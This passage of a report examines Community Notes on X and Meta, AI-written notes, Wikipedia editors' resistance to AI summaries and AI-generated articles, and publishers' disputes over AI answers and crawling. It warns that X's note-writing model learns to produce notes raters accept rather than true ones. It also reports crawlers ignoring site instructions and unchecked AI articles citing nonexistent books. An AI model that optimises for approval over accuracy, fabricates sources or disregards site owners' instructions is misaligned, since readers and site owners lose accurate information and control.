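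Notes that achieve helpful status often take hours to do so. The median time for human-written notes was 5.9 hours in a field test by Li and Bakker (2026), *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*. The think tank Demos concluded that notes had failed to limit the false information behind the British riots of summer 2024, partly because users could see hardly any, according to VOX-Pol's *Crowd-Sourced Content Moderation*. X deliberately adds some of the delay because notes that appeared and then vanished were a nuisance. According to its documentation from March 2025, the wait is at least 30 minutes, and up to 180 if a second model predicts that the note will lose its status. Elon Musk said in July that X would send direct messages to people who saw a post before its note, as Campbell (2026) reported in *Elon Musk says X will DM you about posts*. These messages would still inform readers, but too late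 to undo any sharing.

Speed would not help on subjects where the two sides refuse to agree. DiResta, who has studied election rumours for several election cycles, describes an example in *I Built an AI Bot to Fact-Check the Midterms* (DiResta, 2026). An influencer posted screenshots of the Associated Press's website as it updated the count in the Los Angeles mayoral election, as evidence that somebody was rigging the result against Spencer Pratt. Musk helped spread the claim. The state's governor, the Associated Press and law enforcement officials disputed it. Both people and AI systems proposed notes, but none received the ratings needed to be shown.

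The formula's designers knowingly accepted this risk because they preferred missing a good note to publishing a bad one. In *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation*, Truong, Wu and colleagues (2025) tested the formula on simulated raters and found that it suppresses a substantial fraction of genuinely helpful notes. False claims that one side badly wants to believe are the most likely to go uncorrected, however good the evidence against them.

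Organised groups can also remove a note after it has appeared. The Columbia Journalism Review describes a note that refuted a post by the account Shadow of Ezra and reached helpful status in about three hours. The account then asked its more than 160,000 Telegram subscribers to rate the note as unhelpful, and about a day later the note had lost its status. Researchers at Columbia University's Tow Center found at least twenty more such appeals by that channel and one other. X now looks for sudden bursts of ratings, but only when deciding how long to hold a note back. This may stop a campaign from rushing a bad note into view, but it does little to protect a good note already under attack.

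### Meta drops its fact-checkers

On 7 January 2025, Meta announced that it would stop paying outside fact-checking organisations in the United States and introduce notes instead. It built the first version on X's open-source formula, according to Meta's *Community Notes PAO Request* (2025). Meta's *Community Notes*, last updated in September 2026, says that a note does not reduce a post's reach. The post's author can ask for a review by different contributors, but the note stays up in the meantime.

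Meta says that it now publishes twice as many notes a day as it used to publish fact checks, but the notes mostly address different content from what fact-checkers debunked. Indicator, a publication about digital deception, found notes on 3.0% of the Instagram posts that the American bureau of the news agency AFP had debunked since April 2025, compared with 20.5% for X. The posts without notes included false claims about children's vaccines and about voter fraud in New York's mayoral election. Meta replied that its program is young.

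*Meta's election Community Notes caught politicians — but weren't always fact checks* (Mantzarlis, 2026) covers 6,519 published notes from the month before the midterm elections. A language model classified 1,669 of them, about a quarter, as political. Some corrected politicians, whose posts Meta had not let its fact-checkers flag, but many offered opinions or unnecessary background. Mantzarlis had to gather the notes from a data feed behind Meta's website because the site itself lists only about 40 recent ones. Meta had promised to release as much data as X does.

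Volunteers may also need the professional fact-checkers they are replacing. *Can Community Notes Replace Professional Fact-Checkers?* (Borenstein, Warren and colleagues, 2025), as reported by Miller and colleagues, found that notes on posts repeating a well-documented false story are twice as likely to cite fact-checkers as other sources. If Meta stops funding fact-checkers, some of those sources may disappear.

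Meta is now testing notes in 16 Latin American countries. The Oversight Board, which Meta set up to review its content decisions, advised in *Assessing Meta's Plans to Expand Community Notes* (March 2026) against introducing notes in repressive countries until Meta could show that it protects contributors' privacy. The test countries include Nicaragua and Venezuela, though Meta is not yet publishing notes there. The Board also doubted that one line of disagreement describes every society. Wojcik and colleagues had used a single factor because a second barely improved the predictions, but their raters were all in the United States. Where religion, language and ethnicity divide people in different ways, two majority groups could agree on a note that misrepresents a minority, and the formula might count this as broad support.

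### When machines write the notes

X admitted the first AI note writer on 2 September 2025. Anyone can build one, but it must pass automatic checks on 50 trial notes before volunteers see its work. Its daily limit then rises from 10 notes to as many as 500 if raters like its notes. The Columbia Journalism Review reported that eight AI accounts were soon writing 5% to 10% of the notes visible each day. Indicator found that by May 2026, eight AI accounts were writing 50.3%.

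In the autumn it emerged that X itself ran most of the important AI accounts. Outsiders had at first thought that hobbyists and researchers ran them. DiResta calculates that six accounts using X's own software, the Community Writer, produced 55% of all published notes in September and over 90% of everything AI writers contributed. The software relies on versions of Grok.

Miller and colleagues describe the AI notes as an addition to human work. The number of published notes was 86% higher in September 2026 than just before the first AI writer arrived, and in June, 42% of the posts with a published note had no human proposal. But these figures also imply that people are getting fewer notes published. For every 100 notes published a year earlier, there are now 186, and if X's accounts write 55% of them, at most 84 can come from anybody else, including other people's bots. That is a fall of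 at least 16%, though the estimate is rough because the two figures cover slightly different weeks. The totals are consistent with volunteers leaving routine corrections to the software and writing about something harder, but also with volunteers giving up because a bot usually gets there first.

AI notes are fairly good. In Li and Bakker's test, 13% of their model's notes reached helpful status, compared with 18% of human notes, but raters rejected 1.1% of the model's notes and 4.1% of the human ones. The model's notes came later and so collected fewer ratings, which counts against them in the formula.

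Human raters still decide whether a note appears, and they reject or ignore most of the notes X's software submits. In June the software drafted about 240,000 notes. X's models discarded five in six before any volunteer saw them, and about 40,000 were submitted. Only about 3,600 of those, or one in eleven, were published. Another model checks the ratings every minute and can withdraw a note after as few as three ratings if it predicts the note will fail. This saves volunteers' time, as X intends; the software's notes received only 22% of all ratings in June.

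Like Gieber's wire editors, the raters can reject anything but can choose only from what others supply. Users influence that supply, since X's software looks for posts on which people have requested a note or asked Grok whether something is true. X also trains one of its writing models on what raters have approved in the past. That model learns to write notes that people accept, which is close to writing true ones only as long as raters check the sources. About ten ratings decide a note, and a single company writes over half of those published, so it would matter a great deal if raters got used to trusting notes that are well written. *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* (2026) describes a newer format that gives people more to do. A model drafts the note, raters score it and suggest changes, and the model revises it until its status settles or two weeks have passed.

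### Who controls the notes

X's engineers set the *rule*, including the threshold, the test that disqualifies raters and the limits on AI writers. They are unusually open about it. Anyone can read the code, download the ratings and recalculate which notes should appear, which nobody outside Google can do for a search result. *Applying* the rule requires people for every note, although software now chooses many of the posts and writes most of the published text.

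Volunteers can *contest* a note by rating it or proposing another, and researchers can contest the whole system with X's data. The author of a post has less power. On Meta's platforms, he can ask for a second set of raters but cannot take the note down himself. *Exit* is easy for contributors, but when one leaves, Meta hides that person's published notes and permanently deletes them after 30 days. A mass resignation would therefore remove corrections from posts that are still up.

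Volunteers have no say in whether the program continues. Musk could close Community Notes or lower its threshold, and Meta has already shown how quickly an owner can replace one system of checking with another. According to press reports cited by the Oversight Board, Meta renewed its contracts with its fact-checking partners outside the United States for 2026, but for less money. When the Board asked whether the list of partner countries would stay the same, Meta answered that it was "subject to change periodically".

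## Wikipedia: volunteer editors who kept their role

Wikipedia's volunteers have far more influence over their project than X's volunteers have over Community Notes, and in June 2025 they used it to stop a trial of AI-written summaries.

Jimmy Wales and Larry Sanger founded Wikipedia in 2001. It now has about 68 million articles in more than 300 languages, including over 7 million in English. Unpaid editors write the articles and decide what belongs in them. The Wikimedia Foundation, an American nonprofit that depends mainly on readers' donations, runs the servers and develops the software. This arrangement has kept these editors in charge of the articles but gives them little power over the search engines and chatbots that use those articles to answer questions.

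### How editors decide what stays

Almost anyone can change most articles immediately, so editors do much of their selecting after publication. Their rules require a published, reliable source for any statement that someone is likely to challenge, and an editor's own knowledge does not count as a source. Articles must give competing views space in proportion to their support in reliable sources.

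If someone writes that a bridge opened in 1931 and gives no source, another editor can undo the change, which Wikipedians call a revert. The first editor may then cite a 1931 newspaper report on the article's talk page, where editors discuss the article in public. If the two still disagree, they can ask others to comment, and someone who took no part sums up the discussion by weighing the arguments instead of counting votes. An editor who makes more than three reverts on a page within 24 hours can be blocked. Wikipedia keeps nearly all of its rejected text where anyone can read it, whereas Mr. Gates kept his rejected copy for one week at a professor's request.

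The English edition has 813 administrators, who can block users, delete pages and restrict editing on pages that attract vandals. Other editors choose them in a public discussion or a secret ballot. Administrators have no extra vote on what an article says.

Software does some of the checking under rules that the editors set. Anyone who wants to run an automated program, or bot, needs approval from a group of volunteers. One bot, ClueBot NG, learned to recognise vandalism from edits that people had labelled. It scores each new edit and reverts it if the score passes a threshold. Its operators chose a threshold at which the bot wrongly reverts at most about one good edit in a thousand. At that setting it catches only around 40% of vandalism, and people deal with the rest. An editor can report a mistaken revert, and any administrator can switch the bot off.

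### The trial of AI summaries

On 2 June 2025 the Foundation announced a two-week trial of "Simple Article Summaries". According to ITC.ua's *Wikipedia suspends AI article summarization project*, the idea came from a discussion of using AI to make articles easier to understand, held at Wikimania 2024, the Wikipedia movement's annual conference. Cohere's model Aya generated the summaries. *Wikipedia pauses AI-generated summaries pilot after editors protest* (Wiggers, 2025) reports that the trial was for people who had Wikipedia's browser extension and opted in. A summary would appear at the top of each article with a yellow "unverified" label, and readers would have to click to read it.

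Dozens of editors objected, many with comments such as "Absolutely not". 404 Media's *Wikipedia Pauses AI-Generated Summaries After Editor Backlash* reports that one begged the Foundation not to test the summaries "on mobile or anywhere else" and warned of "immediate and irreversible harm" to Wikipedia's reputation. Another argued that human editors' errors and biases tend to even out when many people work on a text. The summaries, this editor said, would put text from a single AI model with known faults at the top of every article, and nobody could edit it.

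By 11 June the Foundation had paused the trial. Reports differ on whether any readers had seen the summaries by then. A spokesperson told 404 Media that the Foundation had wanted to "gauge interest in a feature like this" and work out how the community could moderate it.

The objection about editing was stronger than the one about reputation. A small, labelled, opt-in trial was unlikely to do irreversible harm, but uneditable text would have broken the rule that other editors can correct anything in an article. The editors were also deciding for readers who find technical articles hard to follow. Because the trial stopped, nobody learned whether the summaries would have helped those readers.

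### Rules on AI-written text

Editors then had to decide how to handle colleagues who used AI. In August 2025 the English edition let administrators quickly delete articles that an AI model had clearly written and nobody had checked, such as those containing a chatbot's remarks to its user or references to nonexistent books. Under a guideline of 24 November 2025, which the programmer Willison (2025) quoted on his blog, language models should not be used to write new articles "from scratch". The guideline did not specify how they could be used on existing articles.

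On 20 March 2026 the editors closed that gap with a rule that bans using language models to generate or rewrite article content. Boing Boing's *Wikipedia bans AI-generated content* (2026) describes two exceptions. Editors may ask a model for basic corrections to their own writing and accept them after checking, as long as the model adds no content. They may also use a model to help translate an article. The rule covers only the English edition, since each language's editors set their own rules.

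An administrator told Tech Newsday in *Wikipedia bans AI-generated content in articles, allows limited editing use* (2026) that earlier proposals had failed because editors agreed on the need for change but found each draft too vague or too rigid. By the spring, the people who handled reports about AI text could not keep up with them, according to 404 Media's *Wikipedia Bans AI-Generated Content*. *Wikipedia editors adopt stronger rules against AI-generated content* (Adair, 2026) reports that more than 40 editors joined the final discussion and overwhelmingly supported the rule. That is a small group to settle policy for one of the world's most visited websites, though any editor could have taken part.

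Enforcing the rule takes a lot of work. Wiki Education, a nonprofit whose courses produce new articles, ran 3,078 of them through an AI detector called Pangram. According to its review of 2025, *Generative AI and Wikipedia editing*, the detector flagged 178, or about 6%, none of them from before ChatGPT's release. About half the staff then spent a month checking those articles. A person can generate a plausible article in a minute, but an editor who doubts it has to check each source against the sentence that cites it. Someone who uses AI and checks the result carefully will probably escape notice, but such text also does the least harm.

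### Fewer people visit

The Foundation reported in October 2025 that human page views had fallen by about 8% in a year, and suggested that people were turning to AI and social media instead. Bots make human visits hard to count. Wikimedia's engineers attribute 35% of page views to bots, along with 65% of the traffic that is most expensive to serve. Bot traffic is expensive because crawlers also fetch obscure pages, which the main data centre has to supply, while many people read the same popular pages, which servers can deliver from stored copies.

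*Impact of AI Search Summaries on Website Traffic* (Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan, 2026) compares visits to English Wikipedia articles with visits to the same articles in other languages to isolate the effect of Google's AI Overviews. Google introduced Overviews to all American users in May 2024, well before it introduced them in Germany or France. If visits to the English articles then fell relative to the German and French versions, Overviews are a likely cause.

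The first version of the paper, from February 2026, put the loss at about 15%. It counted all page views and used four other languages for comparison.

| Edition | Average daily views per article before 22 March 2024 | Afterwards, to 14 August | Change in views | Change in % |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 1,458 | 1,216 | −242 | −17% |
| Japanese | 262 | 239 | −23 | −9% |
| Hindi | 117 | 72 | −45 | −38% |
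| Portuguese | 102 | 92 | −10 | −10% |
| Indonesian | 72 | 52 | −19 | −27% |

Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan subtracted the other editions' average loss, about 21 views per article, from the English loss of 242. The difference is about 15% of English articles' original views. But the other editions started with far fewer readers, so they could not have lost many views even with the same percentage decline. Their combined views fell by about 13.5%, so in a rough comparison of percentages, English did only about 4% worse.

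A later version of the paper compares proportions and counts only visits that came directly from search engines. It covers about half a million articles in each comparison over 13 months. The model is

expected visits = exp(a + m + β)

where a is a constant for each article in each language, m is a constant for each month, and β applies only to English articles from May 2024 onwards. In the comparison with German, β was −0.0561. Since exp(−0.0561) is about 0.945, English articles received about 5.5% fewer search visits than they would have if they had followed the German trend. The comparison with French gives a fall of 4.8%. Together these imply about 100 million fewer search visits a month.

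This average includes readers outside the United States and searches that produced no Overview, so the effect where an Overview did appear must have been larger. It also excludes the further articles people would have read after arriving. The size of the estimate depends on the comparison language. Measured against Japanese over a shorter period, the fall is 16.5%, which Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan treat only as support for the direction of the effect. The finding also assumes that the editions would otherwise have followed the same trend. If English had diverged from German by more than about 40% of the largest change seen before the rollout, the data could not rule out an effect of zero.

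Google disputes the paper's measure of referrals, as Southern (2026) reports in *What Wikipedia Reveals About AI Overviews And Web Traffic*. A year earlier, Google had argued that some reports of falling traffic used flawed methods, relied on isolated examples or reflected changes that came before its AI features, according to Business Today's *Google denies AI Overviews are cutting website traffic in new report* (2025). The last criticism does not fit the Wikipedia study well, because Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan tested March 2024 as a false launch date for Overviews and found no significant fall in the two months before the real launch. The measure does have a weakness: it combines all external search engines, so it cannot separate Google's referrals from Bing's.

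### From fewer visits to weaker articles

A loss of 5% would be easy to bear if it stopped there. The fear is that fewer visits will mean fewer editors and donors, that the articles will then get worse, and that AI systems will give worse answers because they rely on those articles. In *Wikipedia at 25* (Henner, 2026), a former chair of the Foundation's board explains the first steps. Many editors began as readers who noticed a mistake and clicked "edit", and most donations come from banners that only visitors see. Editors also like to know that people read their work. (Henner wrote the essay with help from Claude, and *The Signpost*, the editors' newspaper, printed it with a warning for readers who might find that offensive.)

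The best evidence that readers motivate editors comes from a study by the economists Xiaoquan Zhang and Feng Zhu (2011), which Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan cite. When China blocked Wikipedia in 2005, Chinese-language editors outside the mainland could still contribute, but they wrote over 40% less. But the block removed much of the audience at once, so it provides little evidence of the effect of losing a twentieth of search visits.

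Henner's figures cover a slower decline. Between 2016 and 2025, yearly page views fell by 9% and new registrations by 36%, while edits rose by 37%. He concludes that a shrinking group is doing more of the work, but new registrations don't show how many people are already editing. English Wikipedia's active editors fell from about 50,000 in 2007 to 30,000 in 2014, when its readership was much larger than in its early years, and their number has been fairly steady since. Researchers blamed this fall partly on how established editors treated newcomers. Fewer visits may reduce recruitment, but the way editors treat newcomers has probably mattered at least as much.

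Henner doubts that AI is the main cause of the decline, and thinks younger people are losing interest in encyclopedia articles in general. A more immediate risk is that donations will fall if fewer people see the banners, though the Foundation also has an endowment, which was nearing $100 million in 2021.

There is hardly any evidence for the last two steps. Henner says that the articles have never been better, and Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan do not test whether lost traffic affects article quality. If it does, the damage may appear slowly, first in subjects where one or two people keep the articles up to date.

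### An encyclopedia written by AI

Elon Musk accuses Wikipedia of political bias, and in October 2025 his company xAI launched a replacement, Grokipedia, with about 885,000 articles written by Grok. Grok could produce in months what had taken volunteers years, partly because it could draw on their work. Some of the first articles were nearly identical to Wikipedia's and carried a notice crediting Wikipedia.

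Readers were soon able to suggest corrections to Grokipedia, but Grok decided whether to accept them. A Wikipedia reader who thinks an article is biased can change it, see who objects and argue with them in public. Wikipedia's editors have biases too, and Henner notes that most of those on the English edition are men from North America and Western Europe. Replacing them with one company's model does not solve that problem, because people who disagree with the model's choices cannot change them by winning an argument with other editors.

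### Why these editors could refuse

Yahoo's surfers were employees, so the company could close the directory even if they objected. Replacing Wikipedia's volunteer editors would save the Foundation no wages, and it has no shareholders who would profit. It still has the technical power to overrule the editors. In 2014 it forced a new image viewer on the German edition, whose editors had voted against having it on by default, and locked the relevant page so that even administrators could not change it. After protests, it removed that kind of lock the following year.

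The editors' power rests largely on the threat that they might stop working or leave. Wikipedia's text has an open licence, so they can copy it and continue elsewhere. In 2002 Spanish-speaking editors who feared advertising left to start Enciclopedia Libre, after which Wales announced that Wikipedia would carry no ads. More recently, people who wrote about minor roads set up their own site after other editors deleted their articles, as InternetUA's *Штучний інтелект загрожує Вікіпедії* (2026) recounts from a *Guardian* article. But a copy does not come with Wikipedia's name or readers, and the Spanish Wikipedia eventually outgrew Enciclopedia Libre. The threat is therefore most credible when many editors are angry about the same thing, as they were in June 2025.

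Volunteers and freely available data did not save DMOZ, the web directory that closed in 2017, because people could find sites without it. Wikipedia is in a stronger position as long as AI systems need its articles, but its open licence lets AI companies use them as freely as it lets editors leave with them. The Foundation therefore cannot charge for the text itself. It sells companies such as Google and Meta fast, reliable access to it and slows down some scrapers, according to *Wikipedia is battling for the soul of the internet* (2026) and Henner. At Wikimania in July 2026 it presented a broader strategy to keep the encyclopedia from disappearing behind chatbots, as Claessens (2026) reports in *Wikipédia nourrit les IA, mais l'encyclopédie peut-elle survivre à leur appétit ?*

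## Publishers' bargaining laws and controls on AI use of their pages

The Wikimedia Foundation cannot charge for Wikipedia's text, but news publishers own the copyright in their articles and have spent years trying to make platforms pay for them. Their bargaining position is weak because a newspaper that withdraws from Google or Facebook usually loses more than the platform does. Australia and Canada passed laws to strengthen that position, with very different results. The dispute now extends to AI answers, which draw on publishers' articles and send them fewer readers.

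### Australia's threat of arbitration

Australia's News Media Bargaining Code, which became law in early 2021, allowed the treasurer to designate a platform that had far more bargaining power than news businesses. A designated platform would have to negotiate with every eligible publisher that asked, and go to arbitration if the two sides could not agree on a price.

The code used final-offer arbitration, in which each side names a figure and the arbitrators pick one of the two. Suppose the arbitrators think a publisher's news is worth A$18 million a year. If the publisher asks for A$30 million and the platform offers A$10 million, the platform wins because its figure is closer. If the publisher had asked for A$24 million, it would have won. Extreme demands help a party when arbitrators split the difference, but under this method they make that party more likely to lose. Both sides therefore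 have a reason to move towards the likely result, and often to settle before the arbitrators decide.

Google threatened in January 2021 to withdraw its search engine from Australia, then began signing deals. Facebook went further and on 18 February stopped Australians from seeing or sharing news, which also blanked the pages of health departments, emergency services and charities. The government agreed to soften the bill so that, before designating a platform, the treasurer would have to consider the deals the platform had already made and give it a month's notice. Facebook restored news on 26 February.

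Both companies then paid publishers, and the government did not designate either of them. Rod Sims, who led the competition authority that designed the code, estimated that the deals were worth more than A$200 million a year. The contracts are secret, so outsiders cannot check his estimate or tell how much of the money paid for journalism. But the public broadcaster ABC said it used its share to hire more than 50 journalists outside the big cities. The platforms chose which publishers to pay, and Facebook refused a deal with SBS, the other main public broadcaster, although Google signed one.

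In March 2024 Meta announced it would not renew its deals, worth about A$70 million a year according to press reports. The treasurer could have designated the company, but Meta might then have blocked news again, as it was already doing in Canada.

Australia responded with a charge that platforms owe whether or not they carry news. Parliament passed it on 20 August 2026, according to *Meta, Google, TikTok, and LinkedIn now face an Australian news law* (Stan, 2026). Large search and social media platforms owe 2.5% of their Australian advertising revenue, but they can reduce the charge by making deals with at least eight news businesses. Each dollar paid to a large publisher takes A$1.50 off the charge, or A$2 if the publisher is smaller. No single deal can reduce the charge by more than a quarter.

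A platform with A$2 billion in Australian advertising revenue, for example, would owe A$50 million. It could avoid the charge through deals worth about A$33 million with large publishers or A$25 million with smaller ones. Blocking news would not reduce the charge. The law does not cover AI platforms, as AdNews' *Last minute News Bargaining Incentive tweaks 'a meaningful improvement'* (2026) points out.

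### Canada's law and Meta's news block

Canada's Online News Act, passed in June 2023, left less room for a compromise like the one that ended Facebook's block in Australia. The act applied to any dominant platform that made news available, without a minister having to designate it. A platform could win an exemption only by making deals with a wide range of outlets. It could also avoid the law by no longer carrying news, as Meta did in August 2023 when it removed Canadian and foreign news from Facebook and Instagram in Canada.

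The Media Ecosystem Observatory, run by researchers at McGill University and the University of Toronto, measured the effects a year later. Canadian outlets had lost 85% of their engagement on Facebook and Instagram. Their engagement on all social media had fallen by 43%, because other platforms had not made up the difference. About 30% of the local outlets that used to post on social media had stopped. The researchers estimated that Canadians saw news about 11 million fewer times a day. Only 22% of Canadians knew that Meta was blocking news.

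People partly got around the block by posting screenshots of articles in political groups on Facebook. Reactions to images in these groups tripled, roughly matching what news links had once received. A screenshot still shares the headline, but readers can't click through to the story, so the outlet gets no visit.

NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, found that unreliable sources' share of engagement rose from 2.2% in the 90 days before the block to 6.9% in the 90 days after it. That share can rise without people reading more falsehoods. It would have risen by about the same amount if engagement with reliable sources had fallen by 70% and engagement with unreliable ones had not changed.

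Meta lost much less than the outlets did. Early traffic data showed hardly any change in how much Canadians used Facebook.

Google also threatened to remove news, and tested this on a small share of Canadian users, but it settled in November 2023. It pays C$100 million a year and in exchange is exempt from bargaining with individual publishers. The government had estimated that the law would cost Google C$172 million. An independent body, the Canadian Journalism Collective, distributes the money, and the arrangement expires in 2029.

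Meta now hopes to bring news back without paying for it under the Act. Its Canadian policy director said in November that trade talks with the United States would "very likely" settle the matter, according to a Politico newsletter quoted in *Meta Pressures Canadian Government to Modify or Lift Online News Act* (Heer, 2026). Under the rumoured terms, Meta would get an exemption, restore news and seek AI licensing deals with outlets of its choice, but the account in *Rumours of demise swirl for the Online News Act* (MediaPolicy.ca, 2026) relies on an anonymous official. The culture minister would not discuss any talks, according to Global News' *Talks with Meta ‘confidential’ following reports of possible deal, Miller says*. In early December the block was still in place and no deal had been confirmed.

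### The cost of walking away

Australia and Canada got different results mainly because the platforms stood to lose different amounts by dropping news. Suppose carrying a publisher's news earns a platform C$5 million a year and brings the publisher C$20 million. If a law makes the platform pay C$12 million to carry the news, the platform does better by dropping it, even though the publisher then loses C$20 million. Such a law cannot get the publisher more than C$5 million, even if a higher price might be fair. Australia's new charge changes this calculation because a platform owes it whether or not it carries news.

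Meta had little to lose by dropping news, which it said made up less than 3% of what people saw in their Facebook feeds. Google had more to lose, because people expect a search engine to find everything. Even so, its direct loss may be small. Google removed European news from the results of 1% of users in eight EU countries for about two and a half months, and reported in 2025 that its advertising revenue did not measurably change and that usage fell by 0.8%. Google ran this test while arguing with publishers about payment, and the test could not show what would happen if everyone knew that Google had no news. But the results suggest that Google pays publishers partly to avoid stricter laws.

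French publishers had already learned that a legal right to payment is of little use to a party that cannot walk away from a deal. A 2019 EU directive let publishers charge for extracts from their articles. Google replied that it would show no extracts in France unless publishers let it use them for free, and most of them agreed. Google began to pay only after the French competition authority ordered it to negotiate in good faith.

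### Why publishers could not refuse AI answers

Google uses the same crawler, Googlebot, to collect pages for ordinary search and for AI answers. If a site blocks Googlebot to stay out of AI Overviews, its pages also disappear from ordinary search or appear there only as a web address. OpenAI runs separate crawlers, so a publisher can block them without losing readers who come from Google.

Publishers had finer controls, but none solved the problem. The last row of the table describes the control Google introduced in June 2026.

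| Control | Ordinary search results | AI Overviews and AI Mode |
|---|---|---|
| "noindex" | Page disappears | Page disappears |
| "nosnippet" | Link stays, without a description | Google does not use the page |
| "Google-Extended" | No effect | No effect on whether the page appears (it covers model training and the Gemini app) |
| New setting in Search Console | No effect, according to Google | Whole site disappears |

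Publishers can use the "nosnippet" control to remove descriptions of their pages from search results, but they could lose many visits by doing so. Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) collected data from a group of news publishers and found that Google supplied 37% of their referrals from other online services, more than all other outside sources together. The CMA's *Consultation* (2026) also cites a Google study in which showing less detail about news articles in search results cut publishers' traffic by 45%. Google published that figure in 2019 to argue against the EU directive, and the CMA used it as evidence that publishers could not do without the descriptions.

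### What Britain required and what Google built

The CMA imposed its rules on 3 June 2026, using powers that apply to companies with entrenched market power. The *Publisher Conduct Requirement* (2026) requires Google to let publishers keep their pages out of AI answers and out of the training of the models that generate those answers. Google must not lower a site's ranking in ordinary search because its publisher uses these controls. It must also credit sources clearly and tell publishers how often people see and click on their links in AI answers.

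Many publishers wanted Google to use a separate crawler for AI so that they could see for themselves what it collected. The CMA decided that crawling the web twice would cost Google and website owners much more than improving the controls. It did require Google to offer controls for individual pages, which matter to sites that want to withhold some content, such as investigations, but not other content, such as weather forecasts. Google objected that these controls would fragment search and require more crawling, but accepted that it could build them in nine months.

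The requirement covers only answers shown to people in the United Kingdom, and Google may still use withheld articles if they turn up in open datasets. It also does not set a price, though several publishers had asked for payment terms. The CMA replied that it would watch whether publishers could now secure fair payment and would bring forward further measures if needed.

Google plans to offer its setting worldwide, which goes beyond the British rule. Google's *New opportunities, control and insights for website owners* confirms that the setting does not affect ranking elsewhere in search. Publishers began using it in June, and it appeared on some American accounts in July. Search Engine Journal's *What Opting Out Of Google’s AI Search Features Means Now* gives reasons for caution. The setting applies to a whole site, and controls for single pages are not due until March 2027. Google's reports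 showed how often a site appeared in AI answers but not how many clicks it got there, though most of the British data requirements take effect this month.

Publishers that opt out of AI answers may also lose some ordinary news listings. NewzDash, which sells tracking data to publishers, found that 15.5% of the American results pages with a row of top stories showed that row inside an AI Overview. The company's founder expects sites that opt out to lose those places. Google has not confirmed this.

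A publisher that opts out of AI Overviews removes only its own articles, so Google still writes the Overview from other sources and places it above the publisher's link. Agarwal and Sen found that clicks rose when they removed the whole Overview from the page, but no setting lets a single publisher do that. Opting out would bring back many readers only if most good sources on the subject did the same. A newspaper with exclusive reporting has some leverage, but one of twenty sites with the same recipe or football result has almost none. Todd Davies and Spencer Cohen, two competition researchers quoted by Search Engine Journal, conclude that opt-outs from AI Overviews would be ineffective. The CMA, however, expects the controls to strengthen publishers in negotiations with Google.

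### Regulators and courts

The European Commission opened a formal investigation in December 2025 into whether Google imposes unfair terms on publishers by using their work in AI answers. It has since asked publishers to reply by 28 August on whether Google's new AI opt-out setting is useful (Stanciuc, 2026, *Brussels is asking publishers whether Google’s AI opt-out is any use*). Five French publishers' groups then added evidence from the French launch of AI Overviews (Rijo, 2026, *Google faces EU complaint from five French publisher groups over AI Overviews*). The Commission can fine Google up to 10% of its worldwide revenue, but has not announced a decision. A French press association has separately asked the national competition authority to make Google pay for AI Overviews (Stanciuc, 2026, *French media ask the competition watchdog to make Google pay*).

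American publishers have had less success with competition law. Chegg, an education company, and Penske Media, which publishes *Rolling Stone*, argued that Google used its power in search to obtain their content for AI answers. Judge Amit Mehta, who had ruled against Google in the government's search case, dismissed both claims and rejected a proposed class action by Arkansas newspapers, according to *Publishers report traffic losses as Google expands AI search* (Abu-Fadel, 2026).

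Copyright cases concern whether AI companies may copy articles without permission. *The New York Times* sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023, and a judge let its main claims proceed in April 2025. In another case, Anthropic agreed in 2025 to pay authors $1.5 billion over books it had downloaded from pirate libraries. The judge had already found that training a model on lawfully acquired books was fair use, so the settlement is of little help to news publishers with articles that anyone can read online.

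### Licences and charges for crawling

Some publishers have sold AI companies the use of content they could not easily withhold. The *Wall Street Journal*, which News Corp owns, reported that News Corp's agreement with OpenAI was worth up to $250 million over five years. Amazon reportedly agreed to pay *The New York Times* at least $20 million a year. Meta has AI deals with Reuters, News Corp and *Le Monde*, among others, but MediaPolicy.ca notes that Meta has none with Canadian outlets. About 400 publishers take part in Google's pilot scheme for licensing news to its AI products. Google is also reportedly testing payments for content in AI Overviews and AI Mode, though Abu-Fadel gives no terms.

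Charging AI crawlers for each page lets small publishers sell access without a lawyer, but it is unlikely to earn them much. In July 2025 Cloudflare, a company that handles traffic for about a fifth of all websites, introduced a system that quotes an AI crawler a price and withholds the page unless the crawler's owner pays. At a hypothetical price of a fifth of a cent per page, a local paper whose pages AI crawlers fetch 100,000 times a month would earn $200 a month, while a large publisher with 100 million fetches would earn $200,000.

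Payment also depends on crawlers obeying sites' instructions. TollBit, which runs a similar marketplace, found that 13% of AI bots' requests in the second quarter of 2025 ignored instructions to stay out, up from 3% two quarters earlier. TollBit profits from publishers' alarm about scraping. Technical blocks can at least make evasion harder. Neil Vogel, the head of the magazine publisher People Inc., said that blocking crawlers had led AI companies to approach him with offers. He could not block Google's crawler because he still needed its search traffic.

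Publishers that can block AI crawlers may lose traffic by doing so. Hangcheng Zhao and Ron Berman estimated in 2025 that large publishers that blocked them lost 23% of their total traffic and 14% of their human visits compared with those that did not. These publishers chose when to block, perhaps because they were already in trouble, so the estimate is less reliable than an experiment.

### Who gains

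Large publishers have gained the most so far. They can afford lawyers, and an AI company gets more from one contract with them than from a hundred with local papers. They also influence the laws. In early August the Australian government cut the maximum share of a platform's payment that any one outlet could receive from 25% to 17%. It restored the old limit within days, after Nine and News Corp objected, AdNews reports.

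Australia's law encourages platforms to pay small publishers, since a dollar paid to them cancels more of the charge than a dollar paid to larger ones. But a platform that signs the required eight deals can ignore all other publishers. Smaller outlets may do better if platforms refuse to bargain, because the government then distributes the money by formula. AdNews' *News Bargaining Incentive passes parliament* (2026) describes a 20% supplement for regional journalists and smaller publishers, and grants for publishers with annual revenue below A$150,000.

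None of these measures gives readers a say. The British rules on credit and links should help readers who want to check an answer, and payments may keep some reporters employed. But if careful publishers withdraw their pages from AI answers and careless ones don't, people who rely on those answers will be worse informed. In Canada, readers lost news on two of their main platforms because of a dispute most of them did not know about.

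AdNews' *Meta argues the NBI will leave Australian journalism dependent on its revenue* (2026) reports Meta's objection that Australia's charge will make journalism "dependent on a government-administered subsidy regime". Meta also argues that publishers already profit from the visits and advertising its platforms bring. The Canadian evidence partly supports Meta, since the news block hurt outlets much more than it hurt Facebook. Dependence is also a real risk. Australian newsrooms lost about A$70 million a year when Meta stopped paying them, and an editor whose budget depends on a platform has a reason to cover it less critically.

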